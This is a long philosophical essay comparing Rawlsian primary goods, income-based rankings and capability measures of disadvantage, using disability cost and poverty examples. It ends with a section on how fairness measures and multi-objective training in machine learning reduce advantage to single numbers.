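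Fleurbaey thinks considerations of fairness can guide that choice. For instance, if people have a right to an equal share of what there is to distribute, it matters whether they are worse off than they would be with that share. The method has to violate one of the conditions of Arrow's theorem, because it uses people's preferences about a bundle that perhaps nobody has. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social choice and just institutions*, argues that Arrow's conditions were unreasonable to begin with. The method also limits dominance to comparisons among bundles that are multiples of the reference.

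### Whether the difference principle needs a complete ranking

Formal versions of the difference principle usually start from an index that has already been built. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, give each group's representative a single number and write the principle for two groups as max{min{*x*₁, *x*₂}}, meaning that the lower number should be as high as possible. Because any two numbers can be compared, at least one group always has the lowest.

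Shenoy and Martin restate the difference principle as a choice among arrangements in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. The principle then selects the arrangement with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. They prove that this gives the same result as the usual version when there are two groups. With more groups, the results match if a condition called chain connection holds, under which gains to the top group that help the bottom group also help everyone in between. Measuring the gap requires an interval scale with the same unit for both groups. The usual version requires only an ordering, so it is safer for anyone who doubts that we can measure primary goods precisely.

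In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard (1979) argues that Rawls provides no adequate directions for constructing an index, and proposes a version of the difference principle that doesn't need one. This version relies on a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, and Gibbard thinks it fits much of what Rawls says.

We can use dominance on the three groups to test how much of the difference principle still applies when we have only a partial ordering. B cannot be the worst off, but either A or C could be. Suppose a reform raises A to (10, 3) and C to (6, 4) and leaves B alone. The lowest score rises under any weights, so the difference principle favours the reform even though we don't know which group is worst off. Another reform raises C to (7, 4) but lowers A to (9, 1). The lowest score rises if income's weight is above 3/7 and falls if it is below,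 so we cannot decide whether to adopt this reform by dominance alone.

This result also casts doubt on Rawls's claim that we need weights only for the least advantaged. If everyone agrees that income's weight is about 0.4, they also agree that C is the worst off, with a score of 4.4, and that the second reform would help C. But the reform would also lower A's score to 4.2, below C's score before the reform. To apply the difference principle, we have to compare the group that is worst off now with the group that would be worst off after the reform, and the two may have different preferences.

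But legislators do not have to agree on an exact weight. Sen recommends what he calls the "intersection approach" (discussed by Fleurbaey), which accepts only judgments that hold under every weight still in contention. If legislators can agree only that income's weight is between a half and two thirds, they can still conclude that C is the worst off and that the second reform is an improvement. If their range is a third to two thirds, they can still agree that C is the worst off, but not on whether the reform is an improvement.

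The difference principle can therefore still be used without a complete ranking, but only as a partial guide. It can reject some arrangements and still leave several that it cannot rank against each other. Rawls could accept this for a close call between two tax systems. It would be a more serious problem if it happened whenever a policy traded off money against authority, as in Wolff's welfare example. A ranking by income would settle all these cases, and would approve the second reform, but only by giving no weight to the authority that group A would lose.

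## When income and wealth can stand for the whole list

Rawls uses income and wealth to identify the least advantaged. In section 16 of *A Theory of Justice*, he admits that any way of marking off this group is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests two. The first picks a social position, such as that of the unskilled worker, and includes everyone with about that worker's income and wealth or less. The second ignores social position and includes everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. In section 18 of *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he says that in the "simplest form" of the difference principle, the least advantaged have the same basic liberties and fair opportunities as everyone else "but have the least income and wealth".

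The two suggestions from 1971 can pick out different people. If unskilled workers get $24,000 a year and the median is $40,000, a shop assistant on $22,000 is among the least advantaged by the unskilled worker's standard but not by the half-median one, which has a cutoff of $20,000. In a fairly equal society, there may be nobody below half the median, although some people still have the least. Rawls likes the half-median standard because it draws attention to the gap between the poorest and the average citizen. He doesn't insist on either standard, since he thinks philosophical argument cannot make such fine distinctions.

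Even a ranking by money involves choices. Ana, the housing applicant, had an income of $12,000 and savings of $80,000. If we spread her savings over ten years and ignore interest, she has $20,000 a year, more than Ben's $16,000. If we spread them over forty years, she has $14,000 a year and ranks below him. We also have to subtract the cost of earning an income. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, Pogge compares people whose best option is selling fast food in San Diego for $900 a month with people whose best option is the same work in Alaska for $910. The Alaskans are worse off because warm clothes and heating cost them more than the extra $10.

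### Positions and the people who hold them

Rawls compares only a few social positions because a theory that gave separate weight to dairy farmers, wheat farmers and every other occupation would be unmanageable. He supposes that, for the most part, each person holds two relevant positions, one as an equal citizen and one in the distribution of income and wealth. He thinks we should judge institutions from the position of equal citizen as far as possible, and use income and wealth to judge the inequalities that remain.

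If money defines the least advantaged, the members of the group can change from one arrangement to another. Rawls illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined three possible constitutions for India in 1800. The figures are amounts of primary goods:

| Constitution | Indians | British |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 |

The difference principle selects constitution 3, where the lowest figure is 115. The Indians could object that they would have 120 under constitution 2. Rawls answers that the principle protects whoever is worst off, and under constitution 2 that would be the British, with 110. He adds that nationalities are the wrong groups to compare, because if everyone had equal liberties and fair opportunities, there would be Indians and British people among both the rich and the poor.

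That last claim depends on people having equal rights, which colonial subjects did not have. Rawls never lists in one place what allows us to identify the least advantaged by money, but these passages rely on five assumptions:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties.
2. Everyone has fair equality of opportunity.
3. People with more income and wealth generally have more authority and responsibility too.
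4. Everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within a normal range.
5. We are judging the basic structure, by what representative people can expect over a whole life.

### When rights or opportunities are unequal

Suppose a country forbids members of a racial minority to vote or to testify in court. A surgeon from the minority earns $150,000, and a hospital porter from the majority earns $22,000. Measured by income, the porter is worse off. But the surgeon cannot vote against the politicians who support the law, and if someone robs her, she cannot testify against him. Because Rawls puts the basic liberties before economic gains, her salary does not make up for these losses, and her complaint comes before the porter's claim to higher pay.

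This is why Rawls treats groups with unequal rights as further positions to consider. If men have more rights than women, for example, we have to judge the inequality from the women's position, and it is justified only if it benefits women and is acceptable to them. Rawls thinks such inequalities seldom if ever meet this condition. He hopes that in a just society race and sex would not define separate positions, so that the usual positions would be enough.

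Fair opportunity can fail even when everyone has the same legal rights. Suppose a country's civil service recruits almost entirely from expensive private schools. An electrician whose parents could not afford the fees earns $55,000, and a junior archivist who went to one of the schools earns $30,000. The electrician earns more, but he never had a fair chance at posts he could have filled just as well. Rawls argues in section 14 of *A Theory of Justice* that people in the electrician's position have a just complaint even if they gain from the work of those who got the posts, because they have lost the fulfilment of doing such work skilfully as well as the pay.

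A ranking by money can also identify the poorest group correctly without showing that one sex or race is overrepresented in it. Two countries could have identical distributions of income while women make up half of the poorest tenth in one and nine tenths of it in the other. Judged only by how much the poorest tenth has, the two countries are equally just. Pogge points out that cultural attitudes can produce such an imbalance even where institutions do not discriminate. He notes that Rawls's principle of fair opportunity covers only the social class people grow up in, and conjectures that Rawls expected large gaps by race or sex to disappear in any society that satisfied his principles. That expectation about how societies work could be wrong.

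### How closely authority has to follow income

Rawls assumes that income and wealth are "sufficiently correlated" with authority and responsibility, and calls this "safe enough" for his purposes. He does not say how strong the correlation has to be. The assumption's safety depends on whether the group with the least income and wealth also has the least authority and responsibility.

An invented example makes this clear. Two countries each have five groups, which the table lists from the richest to the poorest. The other columns rank the groups by authority, with 1 for the most:

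| Group | Income rank | Authority rank in country X | Authority rank in country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Engineers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Clerks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Packers | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Cleaners | 5 | 4 | 5 |

*Rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between income and authority is 0.9 in country X and 0 in country Y. Yet income may mislead us about who is worst off in country X, because the cleaners there have the least money but the packers have the least authority, so either group could be the worst off. In country Y, income does not predict authority across the five groups, but the cleaners come last in both rankings, so they are the worst off however much each good matters.

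A high correlation across a whole population is therefore weak evidence that ranking people by money will identify the worst off. It may mostly reflect that directors have more of everything than clerks. To defend Rawls's assumption, we would need evidence about people near the bottom, where exceptions are easy to imagine. For example, a packer may earn slightly more than a cleaner but work under constant supervision, while the cleaner works alone and plans her own shift.

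### Normal needs and whole lives

Suppose two clerks earn $30,000 a year and a third earns $28,000. One of the better-paid clerks has kidney failure and pays $9,000 a year for dialysis. A ranking by income puts the clerk on $28,000 last, although the sick clerk has only $21,000 left after paying for treatment and spends much of her week in hospital. Rawls leaves such cases out by assuming that everyone has normal needs. He thinks a theory should deal first with people who can take a full part in society, and that harder cases can "distract our moral perception".

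Rawls does count some help for the sick as part of income and wealth, which for him include government services as well as private property. If the state paid for dialysis, the clerk would get her $9,000 back and we could record that in money, but we would still have no record of the hours she loses or how ill she feels.

The fifth condition concerns what we compare and over how long. Pogge describes one set of institutions under which the least advantaged earn $5 an hour when they are young and up to $12 when they are older, and another under which they earn $6 an hour throughout their lives. The difference principle favours the rising scale, because the least advantaged expect to earn more under it over their lives. If we compared only the lowest wage on a given day, we would choose the flat rate.

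The mistake is easier to make with individuals. Suppose a farmer who makes $45,000 in a normal year loses his crop and makes $5,000, while a cleaner makes $22,000. An emergency relief office might be right to help the farmer first, especially if he has no savings. But to judge an economic system, we need to know whether farmers or cleaners have worse prospects, and the farmer's income this year is a poor guide to that. Rawls compares representative members of large groups, so one failed harvest or lucky inheritance makes little difference to the result. An official or a computer program that ranks named people by their latest income does not average out such accidents.

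Rawls says it is a mistake to follow the changing positions of individuals and ask whether each change is just. He thinks that if institutions are just, we can accept the distribution that results when people follow the institutions' rules. So his reasons for using income to judge a tax system do not justify using it to choose between applicants.

### Leisure and the surfers of Malibu

Even if all five conditions hold, people with little money may have chosen to work less. In the *Restatement*, Rawls asks whether the least advantaged are people who live on welfare and surf all day off Malibu. He says we can avoid this conclusion by assuming that everyone works a standard day, which in effect adds a sixth condition, or by adding leisure to the index.

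If the standard working day is eight hours, people who work it have sixteen hours left and people who do not work have twenty-four. Rawls would count the extra eight hours as equivalent to the least advantaged full-time workers' whole index of primary goods. If those workers earn $20,000 a year, a surfer with no income counts as no worse off than they are, and he has to find a way to support himself.

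Rawls is willing to add leisure to the index because we can measure it fairly objectively and because counting it does not depend on any particular view of the good life. He says the index could include physical pain if necessary, but he would rather leave it out because information about it is harder to get. He also accepts that if leisure counts, society must make sure work is generally available. Otherwise the index would count a docker's months of looking for a job as leisure.

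Pogge finds this proposal somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide how long a standard day is and how much an hour of leisure is worth. He uses a simpler index for an imaginary island economy, income divided by hours worked. Suppose a consultant makes $18,000 from 500 hours of work a year and a cleaner makes $20,000 from 2,000 hours. The cleaner has more money but is worse off on this index, making $10 an hour while the consultant makes $36.

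Pogge recognises that hourly pay has problems of its own. Someone who must work sixty hours a week at $4 an hour or not at all may be no better off than someone who can work as much or as little as he likes at $3. Unpaid work is another problem, because a woman who works twenty hours a week in a shop and spends another twenty looking after her father has less leisure than her paid hours suggest. A measure that includes leisure still improves on income alone, but to use it we have to know how people spend their time.

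### Nussbaum's charge

In *Beyond the Social Contract*, a series of lectures defending capability measures, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003) objects that Rawls decides who is worst off by "income and wealth alone". She thinks he has a strong motive for doing so. The difference principle needs a clear way to identify the least advantaged, and with a mixed list he would have to weigh goods against each other by intuition, which he wants to avoid.

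Nussbaum argues that Rawls had already created this problem by calling the social bases of self-respect the most important primary good. A group could have the least of this good without being the poorest. Her example is gay and lesbian people in the United States, who she says were in this position, at least in the past.

One can reply that Rawls identifies the least advantaged by income and wealth only after stipulating that everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities. Gay Americans did not have equal liberties when Nussbaum gave her first lecture in 2002, because several states still made gay sex a crime. By the reasoning Rawls applies to sex and race, this unequal treatment would create a further relevant position, and we could not use income to judge how gay people were doing.

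This reply works less well once the law treats everyone equally. Suppose a country repeals every discriminatory law, but many people still despise their gay neighbours and refuse to work with them. All five conditions might hold and gay people might earn as much as anyone else, yet they would have less reason than others to feel secure in their own worth. Rawls could answer that the social bases of self-respect are features of institutions, not of neighbours' attitudes, but that would preserve the ranking by money only by leaving this harm out.

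The reply also makes Rawls's use of income much less helpful in practice. He is describing what he calls a well-ordered society, one whose institutions satisfy his principles and whose citizens accept them, and no existing country is like that. Someone who ranks real people by income therefore cannot rely on Rawls's authority and has to show that income is a good enough guide in their particular case.

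Income has the advantage of ranking everyone. Nussbaum herself says that replacing it with a list of capabilities would produce several competing rankings. Pogge also wants a standard of justice to be specific enough to use, and complains that defenders of capabilities have not agreed on which capabilities count, how to measure them or how much weight each should have. But he accepts that a measure made up of several goods may leave some people unranked. The need for a usable standard is a good reason to prefer income when the conditions hold. Otherwise, a complete ranking by income may precisely measure something other than the advantage we want to compare.

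Nussbaum suggests that a theory like Rawls's could avoid the difficulty by guaranteeing everyone a generous social minimum instead of applying the difference principle. Nobody would then have to work out who is worst off. Pogge points out that any threshold still requires a measure to tell who is below it. But a society could set a separate minimum for each good, such as a basic income and a right to vote, without deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

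A society can help meet most of the conditions for using money to stand for the whole list. It can give everyone the same rights, open its schools and civil service, and give packers more say over their work. But even a perfectly just society would have members who are blind or chronically ill. Nussbaum's objection is strongest here because, if bodily condition counts, one person can be worse off than another with the same income and wealth.

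## The objection that equal goods leave people unequally placed

Like income, Rawls's full list of primary goods can miss bodily differences such as blindness. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, Sen (1979) concluded that goods are the wrong thing to compare, however long the list. Lundgard traces the decades-long debate between defenders of resource measures and defenders of capability measures back to this lecture.

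### From goods to what people can do

Capabilities are real opportunities to achieve *functionings*, which are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A rich man who fasts and a poor man who cannot afford food may be equally undernourished, but only the rich man has the capability to be well nourished.

*Conversion* is the turning of goods into functionings. In *Disability and Poverty*, a World Bank survey, Braithwaite and Mont (2008) explain that conversion depends on a person's body, on society and on the physical environment. What someone needs to get to market, for example, depends on whether they can walk, how steep the road is and whether there is a bus. On this view, it does not matter whether they own a car, a mule or a bicycle, as long as they can get there.

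Functionings lie between goods and satisfaction. In an example Pogge quotes, G. A. Cohen distinguishes a person's food supply, her level of nutrition and the pleasure she gets from eating. Someone with an intestinal parasite may eat the same meals as her neighbour and enjoy them just as much, but be less well nourished.

Sen argues that people differ a great deal in how they convert goods into capabilities. Their needs vary with health, age, climate, work and even size, since a big person needs more food and cloth. He thinks these differences are too widespread for a theory to set aside as a few hard cases. His moral premise is that goods matter because of what they do for people, so justice should attend to what people can do and be. He concludes that people with equal goods can be unequally placed. Adding more goods to the list does not solve the problem, because the list still leaves out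 how much each person can do with them.

Sen says there is an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's theory, because Rawls treats goods as advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between people and goods. He thinks Rawls came close to seeing this. Rawls put the social bases of self-respect on his list because of the self-respect they support, but then compared people only by those bases.

A utilitarian could accept both premises and reply that we can tell what goods do for people from how satisfied they are. Sen answers with the case of a disabled man who gets half as much utility as another man from any given income. Suppose they have 100 units of income to divide, and that the other man's utility is the square root of his income. We can then work out how much each would get:

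| Aim | Disabled man | Other man |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 20 | 80 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 20 |
| Equal income | 50 | 50 |

A utilitarian who wants the largest total utility gives the disabled man less because he gets less from each extra unit. Under the difference principle, if the two men are equal in every other primary good, they get 50 each despite the disability. Only someone aiming for equal utility would give the disabled man more.

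Now suppose the disabled man is so cheerful by nature that with 50 units he is as satisfied as the other man. Someone who wants equal utility would then also give them 50 each. If we still think the disabled man has a claim to help with getting around, neither his utility nor his share of primary goods can explain that claim. Sen explains it by a lack of basic capability. The example assumes only that some disabled people might get less utility from extra money, not that they generally do.

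Sen is cautious about his own proposal. He concedes that combining capabilities into an index is a serious problem, comparable to the one Rawls faces, and that the weights will depend partly on a society's conventions. He adds that his criticism of the other measures could be right even if capabilities are not the answer.

### Two equal incomes

Dana and Eli work in the same insurance office, and each has $32,000 a year after tax. Dana uses a wheelchair, which brings yearly costs that Eli does not have:

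| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Income after tax | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Wheelchair repairs and replacement | $1,800 | – |
| Adapted taxis | $3,500 | – |
| Help with housework | $1,500 | – |
| Extra heating | $600 | – |
| Left for everything else | $24,600 | $32,000 |

Dana has $7,400 less to live on, or about 23%. If the poverty line is $26,000, neither of them is officially poor, although Dana falls below the line once we subtract her costs. A yearly grant of $7,400 would close the gap in money.

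The grant would not help Dana use the local railway station, which has forty steps and no ramp. Eli takes the train to work and can reach a friend across the city within an hour of a call, while Dana has to book her taxi a day ahead. A bigger grant would pay for more taxis, but she could not use it to put in a ramp, because the station belongs to the railway, which would have to pay for the work itself. If the council meets upstairs in a building with no lift, she has the same right to attend as Eli but cannot get to the meeting.

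### Poverty rates after counting the costs

Disability can make people poorer in two ways. Mahal (2024), writing about India, distinguishes an "earnings handicap", which lowers what disabled people earn, from a "conversion handicap", which raises what they must spend to reach the same standard of living. Poverty statistics based on income can show only the first. In Britain, 39% of disabled adults in working-age families are in poverty, compared with 18% of other adults in such families (Iriss, *Disability and extra living costs*, 2022). Iriss warns that direct comparisons of income can understate the gap in well-being.

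The economist Wiebke Kuklys tried to account for conversion with an *equivalence scale*, which adjusts incomes for differences in need. Statisticians already do this for household size, because a family of five needs more than a single person but not five times as much. If a household with a disabled member needs 1.5 times as much as a similar household without one, its income of £15,000 is equivalent to £10,000. *A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled* (Kuklys 2004) sets out the assumptions under which capability can be interpreted as income adjusted in this way. She found that the adjustment led to a "dramatic" increase in measured poverty among British families with disabled members.

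Braithwaite and Mont give figures from her later book. In 1999, 23% of British households with disabled members had less than 60% of the median income before the adjustment, and over 47% did after it. More than half of the households that were poor by the adjusted measure had therefore not counted as poor before.

The size of this increase depends on the scale, and Braithwaite and Mont doubt that equivalence scales for disability have a sound theoretical basis. They prefer a method by the researchers Asghar Zaidi and Tania Burchardt, who compared disabled and non-disabled people's standard of living at the same income. In its simplest form, the method uses this equation:

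*S* = α*Y* + β*D* + γ*X* + *k*

*S* is the household's standard of living, *Y* its income, *D* a measure of disability and *X* its other characteristics, such as its size. The constant *k* is a minimum standard of living. A household with a disabled member needs −β/α more income to live as well as a similar household without one. For example, if £50 a week raises the standard of living by one point (α = 0.02) and a disability lowers it by two points (β = −2), the disability costs £100 a week.

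In the British data, the logarithm of income fitted better than income itself. This means that an extra pound makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one, and that the estimated cost of the disability is a share of income. If −β/α is 0.3 in the logarithmic version, a household needs about 35% more income to make up for the disability, whether it is rich or poor.

Zaidi and Burchardt could not observe the standard of living directly, so they counted consumer durables such as household appliances. This count can miss much of what Dana lacks. If she stays at home because of the steps, she spends less on fares and restaurants, and may buy a better washing machine. Her exclusion would then lower the estimated cost of her disability.

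Public bodies have taken up the idea of adjusting poverty rates for the cost of disability. In Ireland, where one in five people was disabled according to the 2022 census, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Economic and Social Research Institute published *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability* (2025). Its foreword describes these costs as a significant burden that society and the state often fail to recognise. Poorer countries had much less information when Braithwaite and Mont reviewed the World Bank's national poverty studies from 1995 to 2006. Fewer than a tenth of the countries had a study that gave poverty rates for disabled people, and none of those studies allowed for the extra costs of disability.

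Kuklys's figures are good evidence for Sen's factual premise that people differ in how well they can convert resources into what they can do and be. They are weaker evidence that resources are the wrong measure, because income after disability costs is still a resource measure. Subtracting Dana's $7,400 from her income gives a much better estimate of her position without checking what she can do, such as whether she can get on a train.

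### Stigma and exclusion

Suppose Dana gets both the grant and the ramp. Her manager may still give the interesting clients to other people because he assumes she tires easily, and shop assistants may still speak to her companion instead of her. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that such stigma and exclusion are wrongs in how people treat one another. In her essay "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), she holds that egalitarians should aim at a society in which people relate as equals. On her view, a payment to compensate for an inferior body would insult the recipient. The payment would also give Dana's manager no reason to change his mind about her.

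The requests disabled people make of the state fit this argument. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff observes that they sometimes seek cash, but only as one of many measures, and seemingly never as compensation for being miserable. A common reason for seeking it is poverty, since many disabled people have difficulty earning an adequate income.

Anderson's argument is very strong against using money alone as the measure, but less strong against Rawls's full list, which includes the social bases of self-respect. A law against discrimination in hiring is one such basis, so Rawls could say that Dana lacks this good if her country has no such law. If the law exists and people despise her anyway, he faces the same difficulty as with Nussbaum's example of gay people whose neighbours look down on them. Anderson favours a capability measure that asks what people need to function as equal citizens.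 That measure can register the contempt, because it affects whether Dana can take part in meetings and be taken seriously.

Pogge makes a similar point about women in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, but uses it to defend measuring advantage by resources. He argues that women around the world suffer mainly because laws and customs treat them worse because of their sex, not because their special needs go uncompensated. They can demand equal rights, equal pay and the removal of barriers without mentioning their bodies. If they appeal to special needs, Pogge warns, men can do the same, perhaps by saying that they are bigger and need more food.

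Bodies are harder to leave out when the subject is disability. Braithwaite and Mont adopt the *social model of disability*, which holds that disability results from the interaction between how a person's body or mind works and the environment. On this model, Dana cannot catch a train partly because of her legs and partly because the architect chose to use steps. Removing the barrier treats people equally in one sense, since it opens the station to everyone. But we recognise the steps as a barrier only if we know that some people cannot climb them.

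### How much a resource measure can include

Pogge complains that Sen and Nussbaum sometimes compare a good capability measure with a crude resource measure such as average income, which makes the choice look easier than it is. He goes through the differences between people that Sen accuses simple resource measures of ignoring, and argues that a better resource measure can include most of them:

| What differs | Example | What a resource measure can count |
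|---|---|---|
| Shares within a family | A girl gets less food than her brothers | Each person's own share |
| Local customs | Taking part in a rich community costs more | Income relative to other people's |
| Social conditions | Crime or pollution is common | Public goods and the security of basic liberties |
| Climate and place | Heating costs more in Alaska | Income after the extra costs |
| Pregnancy | A pregnant woman needs more food | The needs of the unborn child as well |

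The remaining disagreement is about other differences in people's bodies and minds. Pogge says that resourcists value goods by the standard needs and abilities of human beings, while capability theorists value them by the needs and abilities of each person. The station serves Dana and Eli equally well by a standard that assumes people can climb stairs.

But someone has to decide what counts as standard. Pogge accepts that a resource measure can look neutral between the sexes while taking men's needs as the norm, and says a good one would avoid this bias. By the same reasoning, a measure that takes walking as the norm is biased against wheelchair users. A resourcist could correct this by counting only step-free stations as fully public. The standard would have to change again for blind passengers, who need spoken announcements, and for deaf passengers, who need written ones. With each correction,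 the standard depends more on how particular groups convert goods.

### Rawls's reply

In section 51 of the *Restatement*, Rawls denies that he ignored capabilities. He points out that he based the list of primary goods on the two moral powers, which are themselves capabilities. This answers the charge of fetishism well, because it explains the value of the goods by what citizens can do with them, but it does not answer the point about conversion, because a list designed for a typical citizen can still serve other citizens badly.

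Rawls therefore also argues that the index is flexible enough to deal fairly with differences in need. He first considers people who have at least the minimum capacities for full cooperation. Some of them, for instance, have more of the impartiality and imagination that make a good judge. They are more likely to become judges and may end up with more primary goods, but this does not change anyone's basic rights or fair opportunities. Rawls thinks nobody needs to measure such differences, and that measuring all of them scientifically would be impossible in practice.

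Illness or an accident can take people below the minimum for a time. Rawls leaves their care to legislators, who know how common various illnesses are and what treatment costs. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 members of the least advantaged group will need treatment costing $20,000 in a given year. Covering all of them costs $1,000 per member, so the legislators can add care worth $1,000 a year to each member's expectations. At the end of the year, 50 people have each received $20,000 worth of treatment and the other 950 none, but they all had the same expectations at the start. Since Rawls compares people by their expectations, he can give the sick more without abandoning primary goods as his measure.

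Rawls also says that legislators should extend medical care until spending more would lower the overall expectations of the least advantaged, who also need schools, pensions and a working economy. He considers treatment that returns people to their normal lives urgent, but does not ordinarily count cosmetic medicine as a need.

This answer is convincing for someone with a broken leg, but Dana's case is harder. Her condition is permanent, so any fall below the minimum would not be temporary, and because she works full time she may not be below it at all. The most promising argument for her starts from Rawls's remark that medical care helps to secure fair opportunity and people's capacity to take advantage of their basic rights. Legislators who accept this have a reason to build ramps and lifts as well as hospitals. But to know where to build them, they have to find out who cannot use their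 rights, and why.

Lowry (2018) also thinks that how much people's liberties are worth to them is central to this dispute. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that poverty and ignorance make people's liberty worth less to them without taking it away. We could say the same about the stairs to the council meeting. Lowry argues that a theory can help us decide whether an inequality is unfair only if it lets us recognise that inequality, and credits Sen with widening the range of inequalities we can recognise.

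Rawls leaves aside people with disabilities so grave that they can never contribute to social cooperation in the normal way. He takes it as obvious that we have duties to them, but says he does not know how far his theory can extend to their case. Rawls adds that if Sen can work out a plausible view for them, his own theory might include it or need it as a complement.

### Sensitivity and publicity

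Lundgard compares measures of advantage by two criteria. *Sensitivity* is how far a measure reflects differences in people's bodies, circumstances and social standing. *Publicity* is how far everyone can read, apply and check it. Resourcists often concede that capability measures are more sensitive, but defend resource measures for their publicity.

Pogge thinks we should choose the approach that gives us the most plausible public criterion of justice, and that neither Sen nor Nussbaum has shown that capabilities can provide one that competes with resource measures. Erin Kelly, who edited Rawls's *Restatement*, has also defended primary goods on grounds of publicity. Citizens can look up a minimum wage or a right to vote, but verifying how much a stranger can do with her money is much harder.

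Rawls also once argued that a capability measure takes a stand on which ways of life are worthwhile. Pogge rejects this argument because nearly everyone needs to be well nourished and able to move around, whatever their aims, so a list of capabilities can be as neutral as a list of primary goods. He adds that a list of goods could be partisan too, for example if it included being ruled by pious Catholics.

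A benefit for disability costs illustrates the conflict between sensitivity and publicity. Dana's costs are $7,400 a year. Suppose Omar, who has a different condition, faces costs of $12,000, and officials put both in the same severity band. If everyone in the band gets the average of $9,700, Dana gets $2,300 more than she needs and Omar gets $2,300 less. The rule is public because anyone can look up the bands and the payments. Officials could correct both errors by assessing each person's costs separately, but then outsiders could not check the results without seeing private medical records.

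Individual assessment also costs money. If each assessment takes two hours of a nurse's time at $60 an hour, assessing two million people costs $240 million. Claimants lose some privacy too, since they may have to tell an official about incontinence or depression. People who are ashamed of a condition have the most reason to keep it secret, so a measure that relies on such details can miss some of the people it was meant to help.

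Survey researchers already find disability hard to measure. Braithwaite and Mont report that very few people say yes when a survey asks whether they have a disability. The word carries a stigma, many people think it refers only to severe conditions, and older people attribute their difficulties to age. Asking for a diagnosis doesn't work well either, because many people don't know theirs and two people with the same diagnosis can function very differently. A group of statisticians set up by the United Nations recommends asking about difficulty with six basic activities: seeing, hearing, walking, thinking, communicating and looking after oneself. These questions are less intrusive than a medical examination and probably more accurate than asking people whether they have a disability.

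Researchers still have to choose how much difficulty counts as a disability. Braithwaite and Mont report that in a 2006 survey in Uzbekistan, disability had no significant relationship with poverty when researchers included minor and moderate difficulties, but a strong one when they counted only significant difficulties. A government could therefore publish very different results from the same answers, depending on where it drew the line. Publicity requires it to disclose that line and let others test the effect of moving it.

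Sensitivity and publicity do not always conflict. Anyone can find out whether a station has a ramp by going there, without examining Dana. The same is true of lifts, spoken announcements and rules about who can apply for a job. Checking buildings and rules works for needs that many people share, but less well for someone with a rare illness whose needs nobody planned for.

Rawls acknowledges that people differ and assumes only that their needs are similar enough for primary goods to be a fair basis of comparison. Pogge agrees with Sen that people convert resources at different rates. Their main dispute with capability theorists is whether a public standard of justice should take those individual rates into account. Suppose the railway builds a ramp that most wheelchair users can manage, but it is too steep for Dana. By a resource measure with fair standards, she now has the same access to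 trains as everyone else, and any claim to more help has to rest on something other than an unjust share. By a capability measure, she is still worse off than Eli because she cannot catch the train.

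## Why machine-learning systems settle on one quantity

Resource and capability theorists disagree about how much a measure of advantage should include, but both would include far more than most machine-learning systems do. Lundgard argues that the measures used in research on fair machine learning cover at most a very small part of Rawls's list of primary goods, which makes them closer to income than to the full list.

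### The resemblance to income

Lundgard compares measures by whether they can be a single number and whether they capture a means to something else or something people value for its own sake. Income can be a single number and captures a means. He holds that the same is true of resource measures and the measures in machine learning, but that neither is true of capability measures.

In his example, an online job platform tries to be fair by sending more of its application tests to disabled jobseekers. The tests are easy to count and are a means to a job. But a blind applicant gets nothing from a test that her screen reader cannot read, and the count would not show this.

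The single-number test is not decisive, because anyone can turn a list of goods into one number by choosing weights, and Kuklys expressed capability as an adjusted income. Income differs because it is a single number before anyone chooses weights. Accuracy, spending and repayment are too, which supports Lundgard's comparison with income.

A more serious objection is that most research on fairness compares error rates, and people do not possess error rates. Lundgard defines resources as things people can possess or use, and admits it is "not entirely clear" that error rates qualify. He replies that researchers often speak of allocating accuracy across groups, and that the allocation makes people's lives better or worse. Neither point answers the objection, because many things affect people's lives without being theirs. An applicant can own a loan, but a false positive rate of 20% describes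 a group, and each member either suffered an error or did not. Accuracy is therefore at most a resource in a stretched sense. This does not affect the rest of Lundgard's claim, since an error rate is still a single number and at best a means.

### Training minimises one number

Training minimises the average loss. If a designer cares about several outcomes, there are several losses, and a change that lowers one may raise another.

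Suppose an employment agency wants a model that predicts both what its clients will earn and how much control they will have over their working hours. It can choose among three models with these invented losses, where lower is better:

| Model | Loss on pay | Loss on control over hours |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 |
| Q | 6 | 6 |
| R | 9 | 1 |

None of the three dominates another. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for training with several objectives, defines a model as *Pareto optimal* if no available model dominates it, and the *Pareto set* as the set of all such models. P, Q and R are all in the Pareto set, so the agency needs some further reason to choose one.

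A weighted objective supplies the reason as a rate of exchange:

minimise *w* × (loss on pay) + (1 − *w*) × (loss on control)

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that the agency must choose. With equal weights, P and R score 5 and Q scores 6, so the agency would not choose Q. No other weights would change that, because P scores 9 − 8*w* and R scores 1 + 8*w*. These add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less. Chen and colleagues explain that a weighted sum can miss whole stretches of the Pareto set in this way. They describe another formula, which minimises the largest weighted loss and can reach those stretches. With equal weights, the largest weighted loss is 3 for Q and 4.5 for P and R, so the agency would choose Q. According to the survey, researchers who want only one model usually treat all the objectives as equally important, which is also a choice of weights.

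A constrained objective works differently:

minimise (loss on pay), subject to (loss on control) ≤ 6

P exceeds the limit, and Q has a lower loss on pay than R, so the agency gets Q without having to say how much accuracy about pay is worth a unit of accuracy about control. In this respect a constraint is like a separate social minimum for each good, though someone still has to choose the limit of 6.

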